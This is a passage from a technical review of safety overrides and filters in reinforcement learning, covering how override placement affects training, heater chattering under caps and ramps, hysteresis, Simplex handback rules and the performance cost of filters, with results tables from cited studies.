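Markgraf and colleagues organise these choices by whether the override is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the agent can propose any action, and the critic learns the value of the proposed actions. If it is part of the policy, the agent's action is the clipped one, the critic learns the value of the applied actions, and the gradient has to pass through the override.

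They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. In each, the state leads to a proposed action, the proposal to an applied action, and the applied action to a reward and a new state. Only the grouping of these steps differs, so any policy in one version has a counterpart in the other that produces the same behaviour. The result concerns ideal policies and doesn't show that training will find equally good ones.

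For one group of algorithms, which includes A2C, training is identical whether or not the override counts as part of the policy. A2C's critic estimates the value of a state, not of an action, and the actor makes a proposed action more likely if the rewards after it exceeded the critic's estimate. Neither step depends on how the override is classified, so two runs with the same starting weights and random numbers go through exactly the same updates.

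The placement of the override matters for TD3 because it trains a deterministic policy using the critic's slope with respect to the action. If the override is in the environment, the gradient disappears only to the extent that the critic has accurately learned that changing an overwritten action doesn't change its value. If the override is in the policy, the clipping function has zero slope wherever it overwrites the action, so the gradient is zero even if the critic is inaccurate.

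Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated drone in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions, then let an actor take 50 gradient ascent steps on the critic's output. Without an override, the actor reached the best action, which was safe. With an override in either place, it stopped before reaching that action. In a navigation example, the actor with the override in its policy got stuck at a corner of the allowed set.

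When the override is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't remove the zero from the formula. Researchers instead add a squared-distance penalty to the actor's objective, much like the one for the bedroom. Here, however, the critic evaluates the clipped action, so it contributes no slope outside the bounds. The penalty closes a fraction of the remaining distance at each step, so the output approaches the bound without crossing it. If the best action lies further inside, the penalty alone won't move the output there.

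Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that estimates the total future correction penalty for each proposed action. Gradient updates adjust the actor to raise the ordinary critic's estimate and lower the penalty critic's. Like a reward penalty, this method accounts for later corrections and can move the actor's output into the interior, but it keeps the two estimates in separate networks.

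### How much the penalties helped

Markgraf and colleagues tested these options on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a drone steady in a vertical plane, steering a point-shaped robot past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2. The table gives TD3's average returns, where numbers closer to zero are better. For the penalties, it shows the return with the best weight, and for the reward penalty it also shows the return with the worst.

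| Task | Override in environment | With reward penalty (best / worst) | Override in policy | With actor penalty | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 / −45.5 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 / −49.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Robot with obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 / −48.1 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 / −23.1 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

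Without penalties, putting the override in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs failed to converge. This agrees with the theory that aliasing does more damage when the override is in the policy. Both remedies for the policy version improved the average return on every task, at least with a well-chosen weight.

The reward penalty helped on the drone, made little difference at best on the robot, and lowered the average return on the other two tasks at every weight. On the pendulum, the agent trained without a penalty hardly ever needed correcting, so there was little for the penalty to fix. On the building task, the penalty cut corrections from about 17 per episode to 3 or fewer but lowered the return, so an agent that triggers the override less often is not necessarily a better controller.

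These averages hide a lot of variation between tests, and picking the best of four weights makes all the penalties look better than they are. The −13.6 in the table is also uncertain because its column may contain a copying error. The paper's tables for TD3 and A2C show actor-penalty results for the building task that are identical to the last digit, which is very unlikely for two different algorithms.

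A2C gained more from penalties and was more sensitive to their weight. On the pendulum, it scored −177 without a penalty. A reward penalty improved this to −25 with a weight of 0.5, but only to −156 with a weight of 2. An actor penalty gave between −7 and −8 with all four weights. On the obstacle task, the reward penalty lowered the return from −19 to −22 with a weight of 0.1 and to −56 with a weight of 2. Corrections also rose, from 57 per episode without a penalty to 100. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of weighing safety against reaching the goal. An obstacle always blocks the direct route to the goal, so the best allowed action is usually right at the bound, where a noisy policy keeps incurring penalties.

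*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* is more favourable to reward penalties. In its experiments with a pendulum and a drone, a penalty for triggering the override improved training. Both tasks involve balancing around a safe resting point, where a controller that performs well also needs few corrections. Markgraf and colleagues' results suggest that this advice doesn't apply to tasks where the best action lies at the limit.

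The same distinction applies to the two remedies for an override in the policy. The penalty critic did better on the balancing and building tasks, where the best actions often lie inside the allowed set, while the actor penalty did better on the obstacle task, where reaching the bound is enough.

Putting the override in the policy made training between 3.6 and 12.5 times slower, because the program had to differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update. Hard action saturation would avoid this slowdown, because the derivative of clipping to an interval is simply 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. A designer could therefore add a penalty critic with little more computation than it takes to train one extra network. Neither of the 2022 studies tried this.

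## Why can the override make the controller oscillate?

An override that acts only beyond a threshold can push the system back across it, release, and soon have to act again. Di Natale and colleagues saw this with untrained agents in the simulated bedroom. Around noon, sunlight warmed the room past the threshold, and the heating swung up and down as the rule engaged and released. After training, the rule still limited the agents at times, and their heating changed less smoothly than an ordinary agent's on the same three days.

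### A heater that switches every few steps

A small model with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. In each 15-minute step, full heating adds 0.3 °C to the room, and heat loss net of solar warming removes 0.05 °C. The policy always outputs full power. The override turns the heating off whenever the thermometer reads 24 °C or more.

From 23.95 °C, one step at full power heats the room to 24.20 °C. The cap then keeps the heating off for five steps while the room cools back to 23.95 °C, and the 90-minute cycle repeats. On average, the heater runs at a sixth of full power, exactly enough to replace the heat lost. Running it steadily at 17% would hold the temperature constant, but the policy never outputs that value and the cap can't impose it.

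The room overshoots the temperature limit because the cap can respond only at the next reading, after a whole step of full heating.

### How wide the ramp has to be

The quadratic ramp in the bedroom rule can impose 17%, but it may still oscillate. Let $x$ be the number of degrees above 24 °C, and set $m = 0$. Between 0 and $n$ degrees, the ramp allows a share $1 - (x/n)^2$ of full power, so

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{x_t^2}{n^2}\right) - 0.05.$$

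The temperature is constant when heating equals losses, which happens at $x^* = n\sqrt{5/6} \approx 0.913\,n$. If the room is slightly off this value, the error one step later is the old error multiplied by the slope of the right-hand side:

$$1 - \frac{0.6\,x^*}{n^2} \approx 1 - \frac{0.548}{n}.$$

The error shrinks with each correction when the slope is between −1 and 1. If the slope is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting. The slope reaches −1 at $n \approx 0.27$, so the controller oscillates with any narrower ramp.

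| Rule | Heater | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| On/off cap at 24 °C | full power for one step, off for five | 23.95 to 24.20 °C |
| Ramp with $n$ = 0.25 | alternates between 33% and off | 24.20 to 24.25 °C |
| Ramp with $n$ = 0.5 | steady at 17% | 24.46 °C |

With $n$ = 0.5 the slope is about −0.1, so the room temperature settles within a few steps. With $n$ = 0.25 the slope is about −1.2, and small errors grow until the ramp shuts the heating off completely every second step. The heater then restarts every 30 minutes, three times as often as with the on/off cap, but the temperature moves by only 0.05 °C, so a designer who checked only the temperature would miss the problem.

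More generally, if full heating adds $h$ degrees per step and losses remove $d$, the ramp settles when

$$n - m > \sqrt{h(h-d)}.$$

The right-hand side never exceeds $h$, so a ramp wider than the warming from one full-power step is always wide enough. In a room with these numbers and this policy, the controller would oscillate at five of the eight settings that Di Natale and colleagues tested.

### What sunlight changes

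Sunlight offsets part of the heat loss, so it lowers $d$. On a dull day with $d$ = 0.1, the on/off cap turns the heater on for one step and off for two, a 45-minute cycle. In bright sun with $d$ = 0.01, the heater stays off for 29 steps, more than seven hours. If the sun adds more heat than the room loses, the heater stays off and the switching stops.

Sunlight can also determine whether a ramp oscillates. The width needed to prevent oscillation is 0.24 °C on the dull day and approaches 0.3 °C as the sun gets stronger. A ramp 0.25 °C wide therefore settles in dull weather but starts oscillating when the sky clears.

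Sunshine can cause switching even under a policy that usually works well. Suppose the policy outputs a constant third of full power, which exactly balances losses of 0.1 °C per step, and the room is at 23.9 °C. If the sun then adds 0.05 °C per step, the room reaches 24 °C after two steps, and the on/off cap then cuts the heating in every second step. When the sunshine stops, the heating becomes steady again. A policy that used less heat on sunny days would avoid this switching.

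### A policy that keeps pushing

By contrast, the policy that always outputs full power makes the heater switch in any weather that lets the room reach the limit. Engineers usually call this chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes it as what happens when a controller steers toward a limit and the safety filter repeatedly stops it.

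*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to copy a reaching movement that passed through an obstacle. The filter kept the hand out of the obstacle, which left a gap between the hand and its target, and the policy responded to the gap by reaching forward again. The robot oscillated violently and knocked a ball out of place. A reward based only on the applied action does not discourage this behavior.

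### What the switching costs

Compressors wear mainly when they start. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) divides the €2,000 price of a heat-pump compressor by its rated life of about 150,000 starts, which gives €0.0133 per start. On the 90-minute cycle above, such a heat pump would start 16 times a day and reach its rated number of starts after about 26 years. On the 30-minute cycle of the narrow ramp, it would take less than nine years. Some manufacturers also limit how often a fixed-speed compressor may switch in an hour, so *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) penalises the agent when any compressor exceeds its hourly allowance of switches.

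Each start also wastes energy, because a heat pump runs less efficiently until its refrigerant, oil and pressures have settled. Mulroy (1986), in *Effect of Short Cycling and Fan Delay*, concluded that any control strategy with shorter running times would lower the efficiency of every design tested. Water panels heat the NEST bedroom, so rapid switching there would mainly cause wear on a valve. For ground vehicles and walking robots, *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists the dangers as gearbox fatigue, heat and structural vibration.

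Chattering can also weaken the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit a filter's model to fairly smooth movements, so the model's error limits may not hold when the command changes rapidly.

The on/off cap also puts a jump in the training data that the critic has to fit. A request for full power at 23.99 °C leads to 24.24 °C, while the same request at 24.00 °C leads to 23.95 °C. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, tested the effect of abrupt takeovers on a cart that balances a pole. The backup controller steered the cart to the centre, while the learner had to hold it at the centre, 0.1 m away or 0.2 m away. For the two off-centre targets, takeovers became less frequent at first, but their rate levelled off after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's error rose sharply,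 and learning then stalled. In these cases the backup also steered the cart away from its target, so the experiment doesn't show that abrupt switching alone would have done as much damage.

### Wider ramps and gradual blending

Widening the ramp stops the oscillation in the bedroom model, but the room settles at 24.46 °C instead of averaging just under 24.1 °C. To lower that temperature, the designer would have to start the ramp below 24 °C, which would restrict the policy even when the room is comfortable. With a genuine safety limit, the designer has to accept that kind of restriction because the whole ramp must fit inside the safe region.

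A ramp also works better when the controller makes decisions more often. With 5-minute steps, one step of full heating adds only 0.1 °C, so a ramp of about 0.09 °C is wide enough. An on/off cap benefits less because, although the temperature swings are smaller, they repeat every 30 minutes instead of every 90.

Cao and colleagues built a learned version of the wide ramp, called AutoSafe. It mixes the proposed action with the action of a backup controller:

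$$a_{\text{applied}} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{proposed}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}.$$

The safety margin $\Delta$ falls from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its edge, where the backup has full control. With a higher sharpness $p$, the backup takes over later. Halfway to the edge, its share of control is 27% for $p$ = 2 and 5% for $p$ = 6. The agent learns $p$ together with the policy.

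AutoSafe had no safety violations in five runs on each of four simulated tasks. On the quadrotor task, which was the hardest for hard switching, AutoSafe averaged a return of 741, compared with a return of 17.5 and 50 violations for a hard switch to the same kind of backup. Hard switching did slightly better at regulating blood glucose, and on a four-legged robot the difference in return was small relative to the spread between runs. AutoSafe also trained safely on a physical cart-pole. Its drawbacks are that it alters acceptable actions as well as bad ones and, unlike plain saturation, needs a backup controller designed in advance.

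### Hysteresis and minimum times

Hysteresis uses one threshold to engage the override and another to release it. If the cap in the bedroom model engages at 24 °C and releases only below 23.5 °C, the heater runs for three steps and stays off for fifteen. The cycle lengthens from 90 minutes to 4.5 hours, but the temperature swings by 0.75 °C instead of 0.25 °C, and the policy has no influence on the heating most of the time.

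With hysteresis, the override also depends on past temperatures. At 23.8 °C, whether a request for full power reaches the heater depends on which threshold the room crossed last. The agent can't predict this from the current temperature alone, so its state should include whether the override is engaged. Ahmed and colleagues similarly gave their agents the compressor's on/off state and how long it had been in that state. Choosing the thresholds takes trial and error. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) used a smoothed form of hysteresis with three hand-tuned parameters, and some chattering remained.

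A minimum running time directly limits the number of starts, but it can conflict with the cap. If the heater in the model had to run at full power for an hour after each start, the room would reach 24.95 °C. A minimum off time doesn't break the upper limit, but it can let the room get too cold. The designer has to decide which rule takes priority, and it should be the limit when the limit protects people or equipment.

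Industrial refrigeration has the same problem in reverse. In *Holding the Cold*, Chen, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a cold store in which one compressor must run for at least 60 minutes after each start, to protect it from repeated switching. Compressors are most efficient at full capacity, but an hour at full capacity can cool the store more than necessary, and a colder store draws in more heat from outside. In simulations based on data from a real facility, running at full capacity worked well when little heat leaked in, but quickly got worse as leakage increased. A simple policy that ran the compressor at partial capacity for part of the required hour came close to the best possible result.

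The minimum time for a backup controller to keep control can be calculated. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues worked with a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They ran about 1.2 million simulations of the backup and found that it needed at most 12.45 seconds to bring the robot back from any state in which it might take over. The backup therefore keeps control for 12.45 seconds each time.

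On a track with sharp corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.38 m from the path. With the backup, the largest deviation fell to 0.71 m and the average speed to 0.49 m/s, since the backup drives at no more than 0.5 m/s. On a gently curved track, the backup was hardly needed and the speed did not change. Jäger and colleagues attribute the slowdown on the sharp-cornered track partly to the long minimum time and partly to a cautious estimate of where the backup can recover.

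### Limits on how fast the command may change

A rate limit applied after the override stops the command from jumping, but it also delays the override. If the heating can change by at most 10 percentage points per step and the bedroom reaches 24 °C at full power, switching off takes ten steps, and the room warms by about another 0.9 °C during those steps. A rate limit applied to the policy's request before the override can't smooth the jumps that the override causes.

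In *The Space-Time Transform*, smoothing placed outside a safety filter removed all the chattering, but the filter lost its influence on the system. No run was safe, and the system went an average of 176 m past its boundary. When the safety condition accounted for the smoothing, one design was safe in every run, and another, which delayed full braking a little longer, was safe in 92% of runs.

Designers can also penalise changes in the command instead of forbidding them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that a filter with this penalty alters rapid movements even when they are safe. They also note that a fixed rate limit needs careful tuning and does not stop oscillations small enough to stay within the limit.

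### Rules for handing control back

Early Simplex systems left the backup in charge until someone re-enabled the main controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, lets the network take over again, but under stricter conditions than those for removing it. The paper proposes two rules. The first returns control only if simulating the network for a number of steps shows that the backup would not have to step in. The second returns control once the system is far enough from the point where the backup took over.

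A simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s used the distance rule. At that speed, the backup takes over when the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another takeover for the next four steps. The system was not very sensitive to the exact margin between these two distances, and safety doesn't depend on it because the takeover rule stays the same.

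In the bedroom, the simulation rule would work like hysteresis with a threshold that depends on the policy. A policy that always outputs full power would hit the cap again within an hour unless the room had first cooled to about 23 °C, while one that outputs 17% could regain control almost immediately.

Phan and colleagues also retrain the network while the backup is in control. At each step, they simulate the network's proposed action and penalise it if the backup could not have recovered from the result. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which gave about 71,000 retraining updates. In 1,000 test runs without a backup, retraining reduced the number that would have needed a takeover from 100 to 8 and raised the number in which the rover reached its target from 865 to 970.

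In a simulated insulin pump, the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The researchers had deliberately undertrained that network, so it had a lot of room to improve. Neither test measured chattering, but the override should rarely switch once the policy has stopped outputting unsafe actions.

### Teaching the policy to be smooth

Ahmed and colleagues penalized each compressor start in the reward and trained two standard algorithms on the same simulated heat pump. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learned to run the compressor continuously at varying power, with no restarts in two 14-day test periods. PPO switched between fully on and fully off, and averaged 4.3 starts a day in the colder period, compared with 1.1 for the conventional controller. The penalty alone was therefore not enough to prevent frequent starts. SAC might also do worse on real equipment,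 because the simulation counted 0.1% of full power as running, while real variable-speed compressors can't go below about 10 to 20%.

Neither agent had an override. When there is one, the penalty on changes in the action has to use the applied action. If it used the proposed action, a policy that always proposed full power would have zero penalty however often the heater switched. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* also recommends penalizing changes in the applied action, for robots. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that training with the filter on also reduced chattering. None of this helps if the bound is too steep, because a network that learns to follow a 0.25 °C ramp will oscillate just as the ramp does.

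### Filters that plan several corrections

A model can remove the oscillation from the bedroom example. If full heating adds 0.3 °C and losses remove 0.05 °C in the model, the program can allow exactly the power that brings the room to 24 °C, which is $(24.05 - T)/0.3$ of full power. At 24 °C this is 17%, which keeps the temperature there. The temperature starts to oscillate only if the real heater is at least twice as strong as the modeled one.

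Machines with momentum are harder. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a standard predictive filter made a simulated cart-pole chatter even with a very accurate model. The filter minimises only the next correction, so it lets the system come very close to the limit and then has to make a large correction, after which the controller heads for the limit again. Their multi-step filter keeps the same safety constraints but minimises the corrections over the next $M$ steps:

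$$\min \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w(j)\,\lVert \pi(s_j) - a_j \rVert^2.$$

The filter simulates the policy on the model for $M$ steps to estimate the actions it will output later. With $M = 1$, this is the standard filter. The weights $w(j)$ were $0.85^j$, so a correction nine steps ahead counts just under a quarter as much as an immediate one.

They tested the filter on a small real drone whose controller tried to fly 1.5 m to either side of a starting point, although the filter had to keep it within 0.75 m. These are averages over five flights:

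| Filter | Rate of change of the command (m/s) | Largest correction | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| One step | 30.3 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on changes | 15.9 | 0.44 m | 299 |
| Two steps | 23.2 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.7 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.2 | 0.30 m | 194 |

The ten-step filter cut the drone's back-and-forth movement near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. It did this by correcting commands earlier and more gently, so it corrected more than twice as many as the one-step filter. Looking ahead also made each decision on the simulated cart-pole take longer, by 7% with two steps, 22% with five and 60% with ten.

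The drone used a conventional controller, so the evidence for learned policies comes from the simulated cart-pole. Those tests included PPO and SAC, and the rate of change fell by up to 73%. The method also needs a policy that the filter can run in simulation, so it suits a neural network but not a human operator.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) replaces the online planning with a neural network that estimates how much more correction will be needed from each state. The filter can then correct a safe action now to avoid larger corrections later. It always enforces the original safety condition, so a poor estimate can make it inefficient but not unsafe. In simulations of a quadrotor avoiding two obstacles from 100 new starting points, it roughly halved the total correction compared with a standard barrier-function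 filter and needed less computation than the predictive filter it was compared with. But less total correction doesn't necessarily mean less switching. The estimate also applies to one fixed controller, so it would keep going out of date while a policy is still learning.

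## How much performance does the override cost?

A driving controller that has to keep a safe distance will sometimes arrive later than one that doesn't, however good the override and the training are. To measure how much an override reduces performance, one has to separate this unavoidable loss from losses caused by a poorly designed rule or incomplete learning.

Let $J_{\text{free}}$ be the best return that any policy could reach without restrictions, and $J_{\text{req}}$ the best return of a policy that meets the requirement behind the override, such as never crashing. Let $J_{\text{rule}}$ be the best return within the action bounds, and $J_{\text{learned}}$ the return that the trained policy actually reaches. The total loss is then

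$$J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{learned}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{req}})}_{\text{task}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{req}} - J_{\text{rule}})}_{\text{rule}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{rule}} - J_{\text{learned}})}_{\text{training}}.$$

If the bounds enforce the requirement, none of these losses is negative. Experiments rarely measure them separately and usually compare an agent that has an override with an ordinary agent, which also falls short of $J_{\text{free}}$. An override can therefore seem to improve performance if the ordinary agent has learned less.

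### The bedroom after 500 days

Di Natale and colleagues recorded the best average test reward that each agent reached in its first 500 simulated days. The ordinary agents reached −2.64 and −2.75. The agents with the heating rule and the actor penalty reached:

| Heating rule fully in control at | Tightening starts at the comfort limit ($m$ = 0) | Tightening starts later |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ = 1 °C outside | −2.85 | −2.83 ($m$ = 0.5) |
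| $n$ = 0.5 °C outside | −2.58 | −2.74 ($m$ = 0.25) |
| $n$ = 0.25 °C outside | −2.51 | −2.62 ($m$ = 0.2) |
| $n$ = 0.1 °C outside | −2.46 | −2.46 ($m$ = 0.075) |

The agents with the tightest rules did best and those with the loosest did worst. The restrictions alone can't produce this order. The rules with $n$ = 1 permit every command that the rules with $n$ = 0.1 permit, so the best achievable reward with $n$ = 1 must be at least as high. The differences must therefore come from training, including chance. The two ordinary agents differed only in their random seeds and were 0.11 apart, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

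Di Natale and colleagues also compared four trained agents on the same three winter days. Discomfort is in degree-hours, so one degree outside the limits for an hour counts as 1:

| Agent | Reward | Discomfort | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.68 | 1.28 | 5.03 kWh |
| $m$ = 0, $n$ = 1 | −0.69 | 1.18 | 5.38 kWh |
| $m$ = 0, $n$ = 0.5 | −0.89 | 2.23 | 5.54 kWh |
| $m$ = 0, $n$ = 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.65 | 5.46 kWh |

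The agent with $n$ = 0.25 used about 9% more energy than the ordinary agent and caused half as much discomfort. This was a good trade under the study's reward, which weights a kilowatt-hour about as heavily as half a degree-hour. The agent with $n$ = 0.5 did worse than the ordinary agent on both measures. Again, the restriction can't be why it did worse, because the bounds with $n$ = 0.5 permit everything the agent with $n$ = 0.25 did.

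The ordinary agent changed its heating more smoothly and was the only one to heat in the early afternoon. The others waited until late afternoon, then heated at high power before the lower limit rose at 20:00. The rule permits any amount of heating while the room is between its comfort limits, so it doesn't require this delay. Waiting isn't necessarily a mistake, since the theoretically optimal plan in the earlier study without saturation also started late and used full power.

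That study shows how far agents still are from their best performance after 500 days of training. Di Natale and colleagues trained ten ordinary agents for much longer, and most reached a best reward between −2.25 and −2.3, but one reached only −2.51. They also used a linear program to calculate the optimum, which no real controller could match because the program was given the future weather and measurement noise. In almost 2,000 test sequences, the agents typically used about as much energy as this optimum and caused a little over 20% more discomfort.

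Longer training therefore improved the ordinary agents' reward by roughly 0.3 to 0.5, more than the gap at 500 days between the best agent with the rule and either ordinary agent. The saturation study plots one ordinary agent trained for 125,000 simulated days but gives no comparable result for an agent with the rule. Di Natale and colleagues conclude that the rule does not significantly affect the quality of the final solution. Their results support this for short training, but they don't show whether agents with the rule would eventually reach −2.3.

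### The highway and the pendulum

On the highway, the drivers with bounds finished with higher returns than the ordinary drivers. De Cooman and colleagues penalised drivers for following too closely, driving well below the speed limit, straying from the centre of the lane, and staying out of a free lane to the right. A crash brought an extra penalty and ended the episode. The ordinary drivers could do everything the drivers with bounds did, so their lower returns must again come from training. More training might not have helped much, because the ordinary drivers still crashed occasionally after a great deal of it.

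The pendulum shows the opposite result. With the bounds that keep it away from its right-hand side, the trained agents' returns were slightly lower than the ordinary agent's. From some starting positions, the quickest way up is through the right-hand side, so agents with these bounds have to take a longer route. De Cooman and colleagues expected this loss because the bounds make the problem harder. If the right-hand side is dangerous, any controller that avoids the danger will have the same loss, so the Bounds are to blame only if the designer excluded that side for no good reason.

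### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues proved that the loss due to the rule can be zero. Their theorem concerns a perfect safety filter, which intervenes only when the proposed action could take the system out of the largest control-invariant safe set, $S^*$. If $A$ is the set of all actions and $A^*(s)$ the set of actions that are certain to keep the system in $S^*$, a perfect filter $\varphi$ satisfies

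$$\varphi(s,a) \in A^*(s) \;\text{ for every } a \in A, \qquad \varphi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in A^*(s).$$

The first condition makes the filter safe, and the second makes it the least restrictive filter possible. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in $S^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the reward and the filter don't change over time. The last assumption excludes methods that loosen the limits during training, at least until the limits stop changing.

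The proof compares two problems. In one, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose anything, and the filter corrects the proposal. For the filtered problem, the best return $V$ from each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\big\{ r(s,\varphi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\varphi(s,a)] \big\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $s'$ is the next state. Every corrected action is safe, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal therefore amounts to choosing the best safe action:

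$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A^*(s)}\big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] \big\}.$$

This is the equation for the problem with only safe actions. Because $\gamma$ is below one, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same in the filtered problem and the safe-action problem. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered problem, then the policy with the filter applied has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

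So by the theorem, $J_{\text{req}} - J_{\text{rule}}$ is zero. The theorem doesn't reduce the performance lost to the safety requirement itself, and it removes the loss from training only if the learning algorithm converges to the best policy. Oh and colleagues rely on existing convergence proofs, such as the one for Q-learning with a table of values, which don't extend to deep networks in general. Markgraf and colleagues showed that an agent can fall well short of the best filtered policy because many of its proposals lead to the same applied action.

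The theorem also doesn't imply that correcting the best unrestricted policy gives the best safe one, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that in general it does not. Suppose a heat pump runs efficiently at 95% and at 40% power but poorly in between, and the cap is 75%. An agent that has learned to request 95% gets 75%, the nearest permitted level, although 40% would be better.

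*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to contests between two machines. If both have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered contest, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original contest. An unfiltered opponent that takes reckless actions might still do better.

Wu and colleagues tested a learned safety filter in a game where two simulated four-legged robots race to reach the line at the other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, compared with 56.0% for the best of eight alternatives, though they still broke a safety rule in about 10% of games. The result shows that filtering can be compatible with strong play. It doesn't show whether the filter lowered the win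 rate, because nobody knows how well the best possible safe robot would play.

### Experiments with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on the two simulated car tasks described earlier: driving fast around a circle inside walls (Circle) and reaching a fixed point among pillars (Goal). Both come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. The state has 40 or more variables, too many to compute a perfect filter on a grid, so they trained neural networks to approximate one.

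They used the networks in two filters. The value-based filter overrides the car when a network's safety estimate falls below a threshold. The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding, with a learned backup policy that has to bring the car to a safe stop. They compared both with an ordinary SAC agent, whose episodes ended at the first violation, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps the average cost of violations within a set limit.

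| Method | Goal: final return | Circle: final return | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | same as ordinary SAC | highest | none |
| Value-based filter | same as ordinary SAC | similar to ordinary SAC | fewer than SAC or CPO |
| CPO | much lower at first, eventually similar | very low at first, eventually similar to ordinary SAC | many |

The agents with filters therefore lost no measurable performance. The rollout-based filter also sped up learning, much more in Circle than in Goal.

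The theorem doesn't explain why the rollout-based filter gave a higher final return in Circle. An unrestricted agent can take all the same actions, so its best possible return can't be lower. The ordinary agent's return had levelled off, but that doesn't prove the training loss had disappeared. The agent had probably settled on a worse policy.

The rollout-based filter is also more restrictive than a perfect one, because its backup policy isn't optimal, though this evidently made little difference in these tasks. The value-based results are slightly inflated, since Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations.

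The comparison also leaves out the training needed to prepare the filter. The backup policy trained for 2 million steps, while the driving agents trained for 100,000 in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks if the car and its hazards stay the same, but for a single task, preparing the filter takes far more simulation than it saves.

### Why simple bounds forbid too much

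A handwritten rule rarely meets the second condition for a perfect filter, which is to leave every safe action unchanged. Suppose a bedroom is empty until 20:00. Its upper limit is 21 °C during the day, and from 20:00 the room should be between 23 and 24 °C. The designer adds a cap that turns the heating off when the room reaches the current upper limit. As in the earlier bedroom model, full heating raises the temperature by a net 0.25 °C every 15 minutes.

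The best plan is to start heating at 18:00 so the room reaches 23 °C at 20:00. This is harmless because the room is empty and 23 °C damages nothing. But the cap keeps the room at about 21 °C until the evening limits take effect, so it doesn't reach 23 °C until 22:00. The delay causes about 2 degree-hours of discomfort every evening, which is more discomfort than three of the four agents in the table each caused in three days. It doesn't save energy in this simple model, since the room needs two hours of full heating either way.

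Training can't remove this loss, because the network already outputs a heating command and the cap blocks it. A better rule would use the highest limit that applies within the next two hours, which would allow full heating from 18:00. To choose the two-hour window, the designer has to know how fast the room warms, which the original heating rule didn't require.

Di Natale and colleagues' room doesn't have this problem in winter, because its upper limit is 24 °C all day and the cap never blocks preheating to 23 °C. Their rule can still waste heat in the morning, when the lower limit drops from 23 to 21 °C at 08:00. If the room is at 22.5 °C at 07:45 and $n$ = 0.5, the rule forces full heating for the last 15 minutes, and the extra warmth arrives when the room no longer needs it. An ordinary agent can avoid this by turning the heating off early, as one did in the earlier study. The loss is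 probably small because it is limited to a short period each day.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, give a general reason why coarse rules forbid harmless actions. They divide situations and actions into groups and consider a filter that must make the same decision for everything in a group. If a group contains 90 safe cases and 10 dangerous ones, the filter can block the dangerous cases only by blocking all 100. To block every recorded danger, it must therefore block at least the share of safe cases that are in such mixed groups. The heating cap in the example above has the same weakness because it treats 21 °C the same at 10:00 and 18:00, although heating is wasteful at one time and useful at the other.

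Mootz and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated ball that had to get through a maze with a randomly placed block. They compared three filters, each based on a different neural summary of the camera image and the ball's motion, and set all three to miss about 2% of dangerous actions:

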